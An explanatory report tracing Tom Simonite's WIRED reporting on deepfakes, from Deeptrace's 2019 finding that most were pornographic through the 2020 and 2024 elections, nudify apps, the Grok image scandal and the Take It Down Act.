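# Tom Simonite's reporting on deepfakes, from nonconsensual pornography to the Zelensky video

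## Deepfakes and the fears about them before October 2019

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. The word came from an internet forum in late 2017, where it referred to pornographic videos in which a famous woman's face had been put on a performer's body. Within months, politicians, law professors and newspapers were using it mostly to mean a fabricated video of a candidate or head of state that tips an election or starts a war, which had not yet happened. Deepfakes are a kind of synthetic media, a term that covers all AI-generated or AI-altered material, including harmless uses such as putting a dead actor into a new film.

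Tom Simonite covered artificial intelligence for the American magazine WIRED as those predictions accumulated. He joined in June 2017 from MIT Technology Review, where he had been San Francisco bureau chief, and had moved to editing business stories by July 2022, as Roush (2022) reported in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*. Deepfakes were a small part of his beat. The Washington Post hired him as tech companies editor in June 2024, as Roush (2024) reported in *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*. The hiring note on Talking Biz News highlighted other work, such as his account of how the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google. According to an undated speaker profile, 1619 Education's *Tom Simonite*, he edits the Post's technology coverage from San Francisco.

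Three of his WIRED stories matter most here. In 2019 he reported a count of deepfakes in which nearly all were pornography, in 2020 he looked back at a US election that deepfakes had not disrupted, and in 2022 he wrote about a failed deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Together they let readers compare the harm people predicted with the harm that followed.

### How a face swap works

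The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit user u/deepfakes, who opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace. Members used neural networks to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the method stayed in circulation because the founder's code was posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and other people copied it, improved it and made it easier to run.

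The programs that grew out of that code use a kind of neural network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. During training, the software compares the rebuilt picture with the original, adjusts both parts slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. On its own this is no use to a forger, because it only produces a slightly blurred copy of the original picture.

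To make a film of person A show person B instead, a forger can train one encoder with two decoders. The forger collects many pictures of each person, cropped to the face, and runs them all through the same encoder. One decoder learns to draw only A from the encoder's output, and the other learns to draw only B. Because the encoder has to serve both decoders, its output comes to describe mostly things that vary in pictures of any face, such as the direction of the head, the width of the mouth and the lighting. B's decoder learns the features that make B recognizable.

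Then the forger switches the decoders. A frame of A goes into the encoder as before, but the resulting numbers now go to B's decoder, which draws B's face with A's pose and expression. If E is the encoder and D_A and D_B are the decoders, training brings D_A(E(a)) close to a for every picture a of person A, and D_B(E(b)) close to b for every picture b of person B. The swap is D_B(E(a)), a combination not used in training. The software pastes the new face into the frame, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and moves on to the next frame.

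Two things follow from this design. The forger needs a lot of pictures of the target, which made people with hours of footage online the easiest victims; one commercial service that Ajder and colleagues came across asked for 250 photos and two days of processing. And a face swap does nothing to the sound. For pornography that hardly mattered. For a fake speech somebody had to supply the voice, as the comedian Jordan Peele did in a 2018 warning video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. (By 2019 the most popular technique for synthetic media in general was a different one, the generative adversarial network, in which one network forges and a second tries to catch it.)

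### The Pelosi video

In May 2019 a video spread on Facebook in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to be drunk and slurring her words. Somebody had slowed down real footage, without using machine learning. A video that misleads through ordinary editing or a false context is called a shallowfake or cheapfake. Prospect's *deepfakes are taking over reality* also calls such clips dumbfakes, and says they are made with inexpensive software or by changing the speed of footage. The Pelosi clip drew more than 2.5 million views and shares on Facebook, according to *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (2020). Members of both parties asked Facebook to take it down, but the company refused, saying it had no policy requiring the removal of false information.

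Writers on deepfakes kept citing this video anyway. *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* cites it as a notable example in a passage on how deepfakes can affect politics. Pawelec (2022), in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, points out that two scholars of information warfare, Paterson and Hanley, gave it as their only example of a deepfake in political warfare, and that it was not one.

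The mistake matters because the Pelosi video was the most prominent American case that summer. The video is decent evidence for part of the worry, since a doctored clip of a leading politician reached a huge audience while the platform declined to act. But it is also evidence against the idea that this kind of deception required deepfake technology. The blog post *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) makes the argument most bluntly, saying that simple tricks are enough for an audience that wants its outlook confirmed, and that realism may not even help.

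### The predictions

American politicians had started warning about deepfakes well before that. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected many of the warnings. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, said that threatening the United States had once required aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but now "all you need is the ability to produce a very realistic fake video". Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, thought the technology could "roil financial markets" and "spur military conflicts around the world". A day before the government shutdown of December 2018, Sasse introduced what observers took to be the first bill to make malicious deepfakes a crime. Hardly anyone noticed, and the bill lapsed at the end of the year.

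The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes and artificial intelligence on 13 June 2019, the month after the Pelosi video. Its chair, the California Democrat Adam Schiff, described a "nightmarish" scenario and gave examples. *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) reproduces them from the press. In one, a state-backed forger releases a video of a candidate taking a bribe. In another, a hacker claims to have stolen audio of a private talk between two world leaders that never took place. Expert witnesses suggested Russia, Iran and North Korea as likely culprits. Schiff wanted social media companies to write their rules at once, "not in 2021 after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

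Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, also testified. Simonite later quoted her in his 2020 story: "Deepfake videos and audios could undermine the democratic process by tipping an election". She and Robert Chesney, another law professor, had written *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (2019), the paper that much of this debate drew on. Pawelec credits it as the first comprehensive survey of the harms. It covers the sexual abuse of women as well as elections. Chesney and Citron wrote that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", and more often will make a result look illegitimate.

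Schiff's prediction is easier to disprove than Chesney and Citron's because he named an election. They said "sooner or later", which no single uneventful election can refute.

Much of the argument was about timing. Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox said in 2019 that a fake appearing two or three days before a vote could go viral at the worst possible moment. But Meneses also quotes him, from the same interview, as saying that his company had not yet seen a deepfake in the wild that it thought genuinely malicious.

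The rest of the argument assumed that people trust video. Chesney, Citron and Quinta Jurecic argued on the blog Lawfare in May 2019 that lies in politics are old but that people are deeply inclined to trust what they seem to see and hear for themselves. That is plausible, but almost nobody had tested it in 2019, and later experiments have had mixed results. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested new deepfakes made with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same sort of misinformation in text or audio. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reported an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The two findings may be compatible, since believing a clip and thinking less of the person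 in it are different outcomes. Still, the claim that people believe what they see looks much less secure than it did to the people testifying in 2019.

Chesney and Citron also gave the debate a lasting term, the "liar's dividend", for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake once people know that fakes exist. A politician caught on camera taking money can say that the recording is a deepfake, and some of the public will now find that reasonable. This works without any forgery as long as the public has heard of deepfakes, so every warning about them, however justified, adds a little to the dividend. Pawelec goes further, arguing that fear of deepfakes during an election is enough by itself to weaken trust in the vote.

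Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and a Gabonese politician and others declared it a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, soldiers who cited the video attempted a coup. Ajder and colleagues report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. Bongo, who had suffered a stroke according to the government, appeared in public again. This was not strictly a liar's dividend, since nobody was escaping blame for something on film, but it involved the kind of doubt that liars could exploit. American partisans show a milder form of that doubt. In experiments by Barari and colleagues, only 58% of Democrats recognised a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 as authentic, compared with 81% of Republicans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive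 than other fake news, research finds*.

### What the newspapers printed

Most people encountered these predictions in the press, and two studies examined how the press covered them. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson searched the Nexis database for English-language stories of at least 500 words, published from 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2019, that used the word "deepfake" at least three times. After removing duplicates, press releases and irrelevant items, they had 387 stories, 226 from American outlets and 71 from British ones. Both researchers read all the stories closely several times and coded them by theme.

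They found that the stories rarely described real incidents and instead imagined hypothetical ones in great detail. They called this habit "conjectured specificity". The Times of London asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Trump ordering a nuclear strike on North Korea. The Washington Post wrote of riots and swung elections. The Daily Star wrote that the world had two years before a "point of no return". Some newsrooms helped make deepfakes themselves. BuzzFeed was a partner in Peele's Obama video, Australia's ABC made a deepfake of the country's prime minister, and the Mail on Sunday made one of the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit, which she opposed. They also observed that the experts whom reporters called for comment had a professional interest in the pessimistic account.

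Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson deliberately set pornography aside to concentrate on politics and journalism, although they say that fabricated pornography came up in many of the stories. Their finding therefore means that the press had almost no political incidents to report, not that deepfakes were doing no harm. By their account, the coverage began in early 2018 with the Reddit forum and its celebrity pornography, turned quickly to politics, and returned to sexual images only in late June 2019, when an app for "undressing" photographs of women appeared.

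In a discourse analysis of news articles, Gosse and Burkell, two researchers at Western University in Canada, identified four problems with deepfakes: they are too easy to make and spread, they create false beliefs, they undermine the political process, and they include nonconsensual sexual content. Pawelec cites the study as showing that public debate centred mainly on malicious political uses. Yet Gosse and Burkell's own summary describes the pornography as something people have already made and the political abuse as a concern about what may come soon.

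Citron likewise spoke of what deepfakes "could" do to elections but described the harm to women as already happening. She told Deeptrace in August 2019 that people were using the technology as a weapon by inserting women's faces into pornography, and that the victims found it hard to stay online, keep a job or feel safe.

In September 2019 WIRED published a story by Simonite with the headline "Forget Politics. For Now, Deepfakes Are for Bullies". Unlike most of the coverage in the two studies, the headline gives the harm already under way priority over politics. The words "for now" are a fair hedge, since they leave open the possibility that political deepfakes will become a problem later.

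Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote in March 2018 that people would share deepfakes when the content suited them and dismiss them when it did not, much as they already did with other material, and that careful people would find ways to debunk them. Russell Brandom of The Verge made a sharper case in 2019 by considering the propagandist's incentives. He argued that an algorithmically doctored video is likely to attract a platform's automatic filters, while conventional editing and plain lies are not. "Why take the risk?" he asked. The Pelosi video fits his reasoning very well. But Brandom was only inferring what propagandists would avoid, whereas Deeptrace had been counting what people actually made with the technology.

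## The 2019 count that found most deepfakes were pornographic

On 7 October 2019, Deeptrace reported that its researchers had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Simonite covered the subject for WIRED that month under the headline "Most Deepfakes Are Porn, and They're Multiplying Fast".

*Most Deepfakes Are Porn, and They're Multiplying Fast*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reproduces the part of the story about Danielle Citron, who by then taught at Boston University. Citron calls a pornographic deepfake made without the person's consent an "invasion of sexual privacy". By that description, the video invades the person's privacy even if nobody believes it is real. Simonite notes that the porn industry helped pioneer VHS tapes, pop-up ads and streaming video. Citron draws a grimmer lesson from the history of technology, that people "use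 what's ready and at hand to torment women".

At the time, at least 46 states and the District of Columbia had laws against revenge porn, the sharing of intimate images without consent. Citron had helped spur those laws. A week earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed a bill allowing people edited into sexually explicit material without their consent to sue whoever created or disclosed it. Citron was also talking with members of both parties in Congress about federal penalties for distributing malicious forgeries, and said she was encouraged by how quickly they had taken up the idea. It took more than five years for a federal law on such images to pass.

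### How Deeptrace counted

An appendix to the report explains how Ajder and his co-authors collected their figures in June and July 2019. They searched Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website", followed links from deepfake forums, and found nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which hosted 13,254 videos. They then typed "deepfake" into the search boxes of the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites and recorded the number of results. One site had disabled that search term, so they searched it manually. They found 802 deepfake videos across eight of the ten sites.

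To count non-pornographic deepfakes, the researchers looked at YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A YouTube search for "deepfake" also returns videos that only discuss deepfakes, so they counted videos from channels that mostly or only published deepfakes, and checked each one by eye.

The two kinds of pornography site had 13,254 and 802 videos. Together that is 14,056, or 95.8% of the 14,678 videos counted, which agrees with the headline percentage. The other 622 were not pornographic. Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, so the total had risen by 84% in about seven months, less than the "almost 100%" given in the report. At a constant percentage rate, the total would double in 7 × ln 2 / ln 1.84, or about eight months.

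"Multiplying fast" was a fair headline, but it rested on only two counts, which cannot establish a constant rate. SouthGATV's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*, a copy of a CNN Business story, quotes Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness as saying that the number was growing significantly but "not growing exponentially yet". The December count was also Deeptrace's first, and some of the increase may reflect better searching.

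The researchers looked more closely at five of the pornography sites. The four that displayed view counts had more than 134 million views in total. Software extracted names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender, nationality and profession. Every person identified was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. A quarter were South Korean pop singers, even though the search covered only the English-language internet.

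On 14 YouTube channels known for publishing deepfakes, by contrast, 61% of the subjects were men and 12% were politicians. Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's chief executive, told Vice that this sample contained fewer than 500 videos, compared with 7,144 from the pornography sites. The YouTube sample therefore included about sixty videos of politicians at most.

### What the count could miss

Nobody who wants the public to mistake a fake speech for a real one will tag it "deepfake" or post it on a deepfake channel, so Deeptrace's method could hardly have found the kind of video that worried the senators. The 96% is still reliable as a rough share. Even if there were no unlabelled pornography, another 13,434 unlabelled non-pornographic deepfakes would have to have been circulating for pornography to drop to half of the total.

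The lack of known cases is better evidence on political fakes. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported that Deeptrace had found no deepfakes used in disinformation campaigns. A fake meant to swing a national election has to reach many people, including journalists, so it would be harder to hide than one sent privately to a few officials.

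The total is less certain than the percentage. Two of the nine dedicated sites had some videos that may not have used AI. The researchers counted these videos but left both sites out of their closer analysis. The five sites they analysed had 7,144 videos, so the other four, including the two doubtful ones, had 6,110. Excluding all 6,110 would cut the total to 8,568, but pornography would still make up 93% of it.

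The figure for entertainers is much less reliable. Wikidata covers well-known people, and a student whose classmate has put her face into a pornographic video will usually have no entry. Ajder and colleagues say that deepfake pornography had already harmed private individuals, but their method could not show how many. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that they had largely skipped the dark web.

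Deeptrace, which did the count, sold deepfake detection and stood to gain from alarm about deepfakes. That is a reason to be careful with the growth figure and the report's more dramatic language, but less so with the 96%, which anyone could roughly check by visiting the same kinds of site. Two academics who welcomed the report, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, told IEEE Spectrum that the next count should come from a university and go through peer review.

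Even a perfect count of the videos would not measure how much harm they did. One fake released the night before an election could matter more than thousands of obscure clips, and one pornographic video could wreck a private woman's life while adding almost nothing to the total of 134 million views. Measuring harm would require finding out what happened to the people in the videos, which Deeptrace did not try to do.

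Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes a fabricated pornographic video that people circulated in 2018 to punish the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub for speaking out. Few viewers thought it was real, yet it set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Mahr builds on philosophers who argue that making and sharing such images without consent is itself wrong, whether or not the images deceive anyone. Citron made a similar point to Simonite. Because these images can do harm without deceiving anyone, the poor image quality that made political deepfakes unconvincing in 2019 offered women much less protection.

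Ayyub's case also shows that "pornographic" and "political" overlap. That video would count among the 96%, although its makers were trying to silence a journalist. Mahr also mentions sexual deepfakes of Kamala Harris and Giorgia Meloni. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had asked him to examine videos, many of which purported to show them in compromising sexual situations. So Deeptrace's percentage isn't the share of deepfakes that had nothing to do with politics.

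### Gabon and Malaysia

In the foreword to Deeptrace's report, Patrini called events in Gabon and Malaysia "possibly the most powerful indications" that deepfakes were already destabilizing political processes. But forensic experts had found no sign of manipulation in the video at the centre of either case.

The Gabonese video was the New Year's address by President Ali Bongo that preceded the failed coup of January 2019. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, told Mother Jones that the president's eyes moved out of step with his jaw. Other critics pointed out that Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Farid thought something looked wrong but would not say for certain. Deeptrace told the magazine in March 2019 that it did not believe the video was a deepfake, though it was not certain either. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist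 who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain how he looked and spoke.

The soldiers' statement fits Essangui's reading. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts about the president's ability" to do his job, according to TimesLIVE's *Gabon soldiers seize state radio in apparent coup attempt* (2019). Rumours of a deepfake may well have added to the tension, but Obiang's stated complaint was about a sick president in a genuine video.

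A sex video that appeared in Malaysia in June 2019 allegedly showed the economic affairs minister, Azmin Ali, with a male aide to another minister. Sex between men is illegal there. The aide said the video was real, and police arrested him. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, argued that it was a deepfake made to ruin him. Police later said that facial recognition had failed to link the man in the video to the minister, and that the leader of a political party had paid to have it made and distributed, Amy Chew reported in the South China Morning Post.

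In January 2020 the attorney general announced that he would not prosecute anyone. According to Malaysiakini's *Sex videos* (2020), the national cybersecurity agency had judged the videos authentic, but the picture quality was too poor to identify the men.

"Authentic" here means that nobody had altered the footage, not that the man in it was Azmin. The public evidence does not settle whether he was. If he was, calling the video a deepfake was a clear example of the liar's dividend. If he was someone else, Azmin was right to deny that it was him and wrong only about how his enemies had made the video.

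The conclusions of Deeptrace's report, which are more careful than its foreword, say that "awareness of deepfakes alone" was destabilizing politics. Ajder likewise told MIT Technology Review that doubt about real footage was the more tangible threat. This worry is reasonable, and Malaysia may be an example, but neither case showed a deepfake doing political damage.

### What other outlets emphasised

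Newsrooms took quite different stories from the same report. Vice used it to criticize politicians and the press for panicking about elections while people mainly used deepfakes to harass women. CNN Business called pornography the more immediate issue. Simonite's headline shared their emphasis, which was sound but not unusual that week.

Other outlets gave politics more space. An AFP story published by Rappler, *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'* (2019), covered both subjects together, and MIT Technology Review opened with Gabon. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) ran the subheading "Deepfake prompts coup attempt" above text explaining that people had mistakenly called the video a deepfake. It also misidentified Gabon's president as Bruno Moubamba, who had accused the government of forgery. Dazed misreported the main figure, writing that 96% of deepfake videos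 featured women.

*From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019) gave Fortune's readers a business story, highlighting a British energy firm that lost $243,000 after a caller impersonated the head of its German parent company, supposedly with a synthetic voice. Deeptrace's account of the fraud is more cautious, because nobody had released a recording or other proof that the voice was synthetic. Croft's survey of the law covers a House bill against synthetic media that deceives, defrauds or destabilizes the public, and letters in which Marco Rubio and Mark Warner pressed 11 social media companies about foreign threats to the coming election. Simonite instead asked Citron what the law offered the women in the videos.

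### From DeepNude to Grok

Deeptrace counted videos, but much of the later abuse involved still images. Its report includes a case study of an early example, DeepNude, an app that went on sale on 23 June 2019. The app took a photograph of a clothed woman and replaced the clothes with a generated naked body. Its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it did not work on men. It needed one photograph and about thirty seconds, far less than a face swap. The free version put a large watermark on its images, and a $50 licence reduced it to a small one.

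Four days after DeepNude launched, Samantha Cole published a critical article about it on Motherboard, Vice's technology site. The rush of visitors knocked DeepNude's website offline within a day. The creators withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude", and then sold it to an anonymous buyer after listing it for $30,000. Other people were already repackaging the software, and two new services offered what they said was an improved version for as little as $1 a photo. The figure of 95,464 active users in June comes from the sellers' own listing, so the true number may have been lower. The app required little of the skill and effort that had limited face swaps, and programs of this kind are now known as "nudify" apps.

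Later counts of deepfake videos had similar results to Deeptrace's but were no more rigorous. In 2020 the company, by then called Sensity, reported further growth and a spread into mainstream pornography sites, according to InsideHook. Patrini told WIRED that those sites did not really consider it a problem. In 2023 the tech blog Security Hero put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98%, a figure Mahr still cited in an academic journal in 2026. The two-point increase over Deeptrace's figure means little, since a different organisation did the counting.

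The largest recent case involved a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is available through Musk's social network X, and it offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. By January 2026 people were using it to make realistic sexualized pictures of real women, and researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and that other countries opened or widened investigations. The company then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images.

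In 2019, a person who wanted a pornographic deepfake picture had to find a specialist site or get a difficult program to work. Grok later offered the tool in the same place as a huge audience.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the federal law immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic. Treating the two alike fits Citron's idea of sexual privacy better than the theory that deepfakes are harmful because they deceive. Almost every state already had its own criminal rules on deepfakes when Trump signed the act.

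Online platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to let victims request the removal of an image, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and reminded 15 large companies, including X, of their duties. It soon warned 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

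The removal duty is weak against image generators because it begins when a victim finds the picture and complains, and it covers only identical copies. A person with a nudify app can make a slightly different picture in seconds. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency's known steps up to then were letters, guidance and the complaints site.

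In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun the apps but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. xAI has also sued one of its users for generating sexualized images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

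Virginia and Oregon also blame the company, and on 23 November 2026 their attorneys general sued several of Musk's businesses under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the businesses removed industry-standard safeguards, instructed Grok to "assume good intent", and misled the public in January about their fixes. It also argues that limiting the tool to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections and that the people misusing the tool should be prosecuted. Rankin notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism about Grok. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and will have to prove at trial how many there were.

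## The 2020 election and the deepfakes that did not appear

Most American warnings about political deepfakes had focused on the presidential election of 3 November 2020. Thirteen days after the vote, WIRED published Simonite's story "What Happened to the Deepfake Threat to the Election?" Meneses, who had just begun a paper on the same question, quotes the story repeatedly.

Part of Simonite's evidence came from Twitter's summary of its election work. The company had put warning labels on 300,000 tweets since 27 October, or 0.2% of all election-related posts in that period. The summary did not mention deepfakes. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies leave things out of blog posts for many reasons, but other reporters had also found very little. Two days before the vote, VentureBeat's *Deepfakes may not have upended the 2020 U.S. election* described the technology's role as "little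 more than a cameo". A month earlier, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* had named one notable exception, a faked video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump had tweeted.

Meneses found a few other cases. A 64-page dossier on the supposed Chinese business connections of Biden's son Hunter was attributed to Martin Aspen, a nonexistent analyst with an AI-generated portrait. The advocacy group RepresentUs released deepfake advertisements in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un said they had no need to interfere because Americans were damaging their own democracy. None of these closely resembled the bribery video that Adam Schiff had described to the House Intelligence Committee. *Meme Warfare*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later cited Simonite's story for the conclusion that deepfakes had not influenced the result. As an example of a deception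 that did catch on, it gave a viral debate clip in which a crease in Biden's shirt looked like a wire.

### Three explanations

In 2019, Paul Barrett of New York University put deepfakes first in a list of disinformation predictions for 2020. Barrett suggests in Simonite's story that the warnings may have worked by convincing would-be forgers that somebody would quickly expose their clips as fake. He also warns that the threat remains.

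Meneses expands this suggestion into an argument about deterrence. In January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove video edited or synthesized in a way that would make an average person wrongly believe the subject had said certain words. Twitter followed in February with a broader policy on manipulated media likely to cause harm. California prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, and Texas also passed a law. A federal act that Trump signed in December 2019 required the government to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at American elections. Meneses thinks these measures, together with a public more alert to disinformation, deterred some forgers. He adds that the platforms' software very likely stopped several deepfakes before anyone saw them, but gives no examples.

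The platform rules are the more believable explanation. Laws in two states cannot explain the absence of deepfakes in the other 48, and a forger in Moscow has little reason to fear California law. Simonite's story also included a fact that fits poorly with Barrett's account: the program that won a Facebook deepfake detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection. If forgers did expect exposure, they had more reason to worry about journalists than about software. Simonite wrote that fact-checkers and journalists had handled the disinformation of 2020 better than many had feared, and experts told NPR that people would quickly debunk a fake of a national candidate.

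Forgers may also not have needed deepfakes. Hany Farid, the forensics expert, compared the deepfake to a bazooka and spliced video to a slingshot. "And it turns out the slingshot works," he told NPR. Deepfakes were still hard to make. Matt Turek, who ran the office for detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said nobody could yet download an app, give it a script and get a convincing fake. Simonite likewise expected conventional video production to remain the easier way to fake reality "for a while yet".

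Tim Hwang made the same case in a July 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He wrote that sophisticated forgers had to avoid leaving traces that identified them, spend time training a model and find enough footage of the target. The need to hide is a form of deterrence, so his report supports both explanations. But as VentureBeat noted, Hwang concluded that tailored deepfakes from skilled forgers would become a greater threat later.

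Perhaps people had overestimated deepfakes from the start. A year before the election, the security company Nisos predicted that disinformation campaigns would not use them widely in the near term. Meneses describes this forecast as a clear minority opinion. Simonite observed that deepfakes had "earned a reputation for unique and deadly precision" although most still weren't very good. Experiments by Barari and colleagues suggest that even a good deepfake is less powerful than the warnings assumed.

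### Why one election could not settle it

Each of these explanations would account for an election with almost no deepfakes. If that outcome was about as likely with frightened forgers as with forgers who preferred simpler tricks, it barely changes the odds between those two explanations.

Deterrence is especially hard to test this way, because the harm doesn't appear whether a warning worked or was a false alarm. Meneses accepts that the warnings were apparently exaggerated or premature, but credits the exaggeration with preventing the harm. By that reasoning, the people who gave the warnings could hardly have been wrong, whether or not a flood of deepfakes appeared. Meneses does also agree with Gary Grossman, who wrote the VentureBeat article, that the reason for the deepfakes' absence is "a matter of conjecture".

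Later elections are more informative because deepfakes had become much easier to make. If difficulty had held forgers back, deepfakes should have become common. If fear had held them back, deepfakes should have stayed rare where the rules were strict and spread where they were lax. If people had overestimated the power of deepfakes, even a large number should have had little effect on results.

### The elections of 2024

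In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded phone call in which a deepfake of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The call reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Five years of warnings about deepfakes had not deterred the person who made it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million.

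Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that a voice impersonator could have recorded the message about as easily. They also argue that the call could only work on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because politicians do send recorded calls to voters. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

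Kapoor and Narayanan's wider review covered all 78 cases in a database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide, which WIRED compiled after Simonite left. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the campaign's materials, for example by translating a speech. They estimated that making something similar to each deceptive item without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of these items was a video with a hired actor that the database had wrongly listed as AI.

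The review supports Farid's slingshot comparison, with some reservations. The database contained only cases that somebody had noticed, as did Deeptrace's count. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were assessing their own forecast. And a forger who could have hired an actor for $300 might not have bothered.

Their figures for cheapfakes don't depend on those judgements. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 American election, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. The deterrence explanation doesn't easily account for these numbers. Meneses had warned that the American result might not repeat elsewhere, because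 most of the world had made little effort against malicious deepfakes, yet forgers in India and Bangladesh also mostly used simpler methods.

In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Realistic attacks, the kind that had dominated the predictions, made up 11.6%, or about eight items. Another 10.1% were realistic and flattering. The other 78.3% were obviously unreal, such as pictures that used P'Nut, a famous dead squirrel, to support Trump. Wack and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to make realistic attacks with newer tools than with traditional editing. The sample is small, but it gives little support to the idea that better software automatically produces more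 deception. They caution that an image nobody believes can still affect how people feel about a candidate.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later American campaigns were using deepfakes openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements generated or enhanced with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220, worth $137 million. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the final total at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

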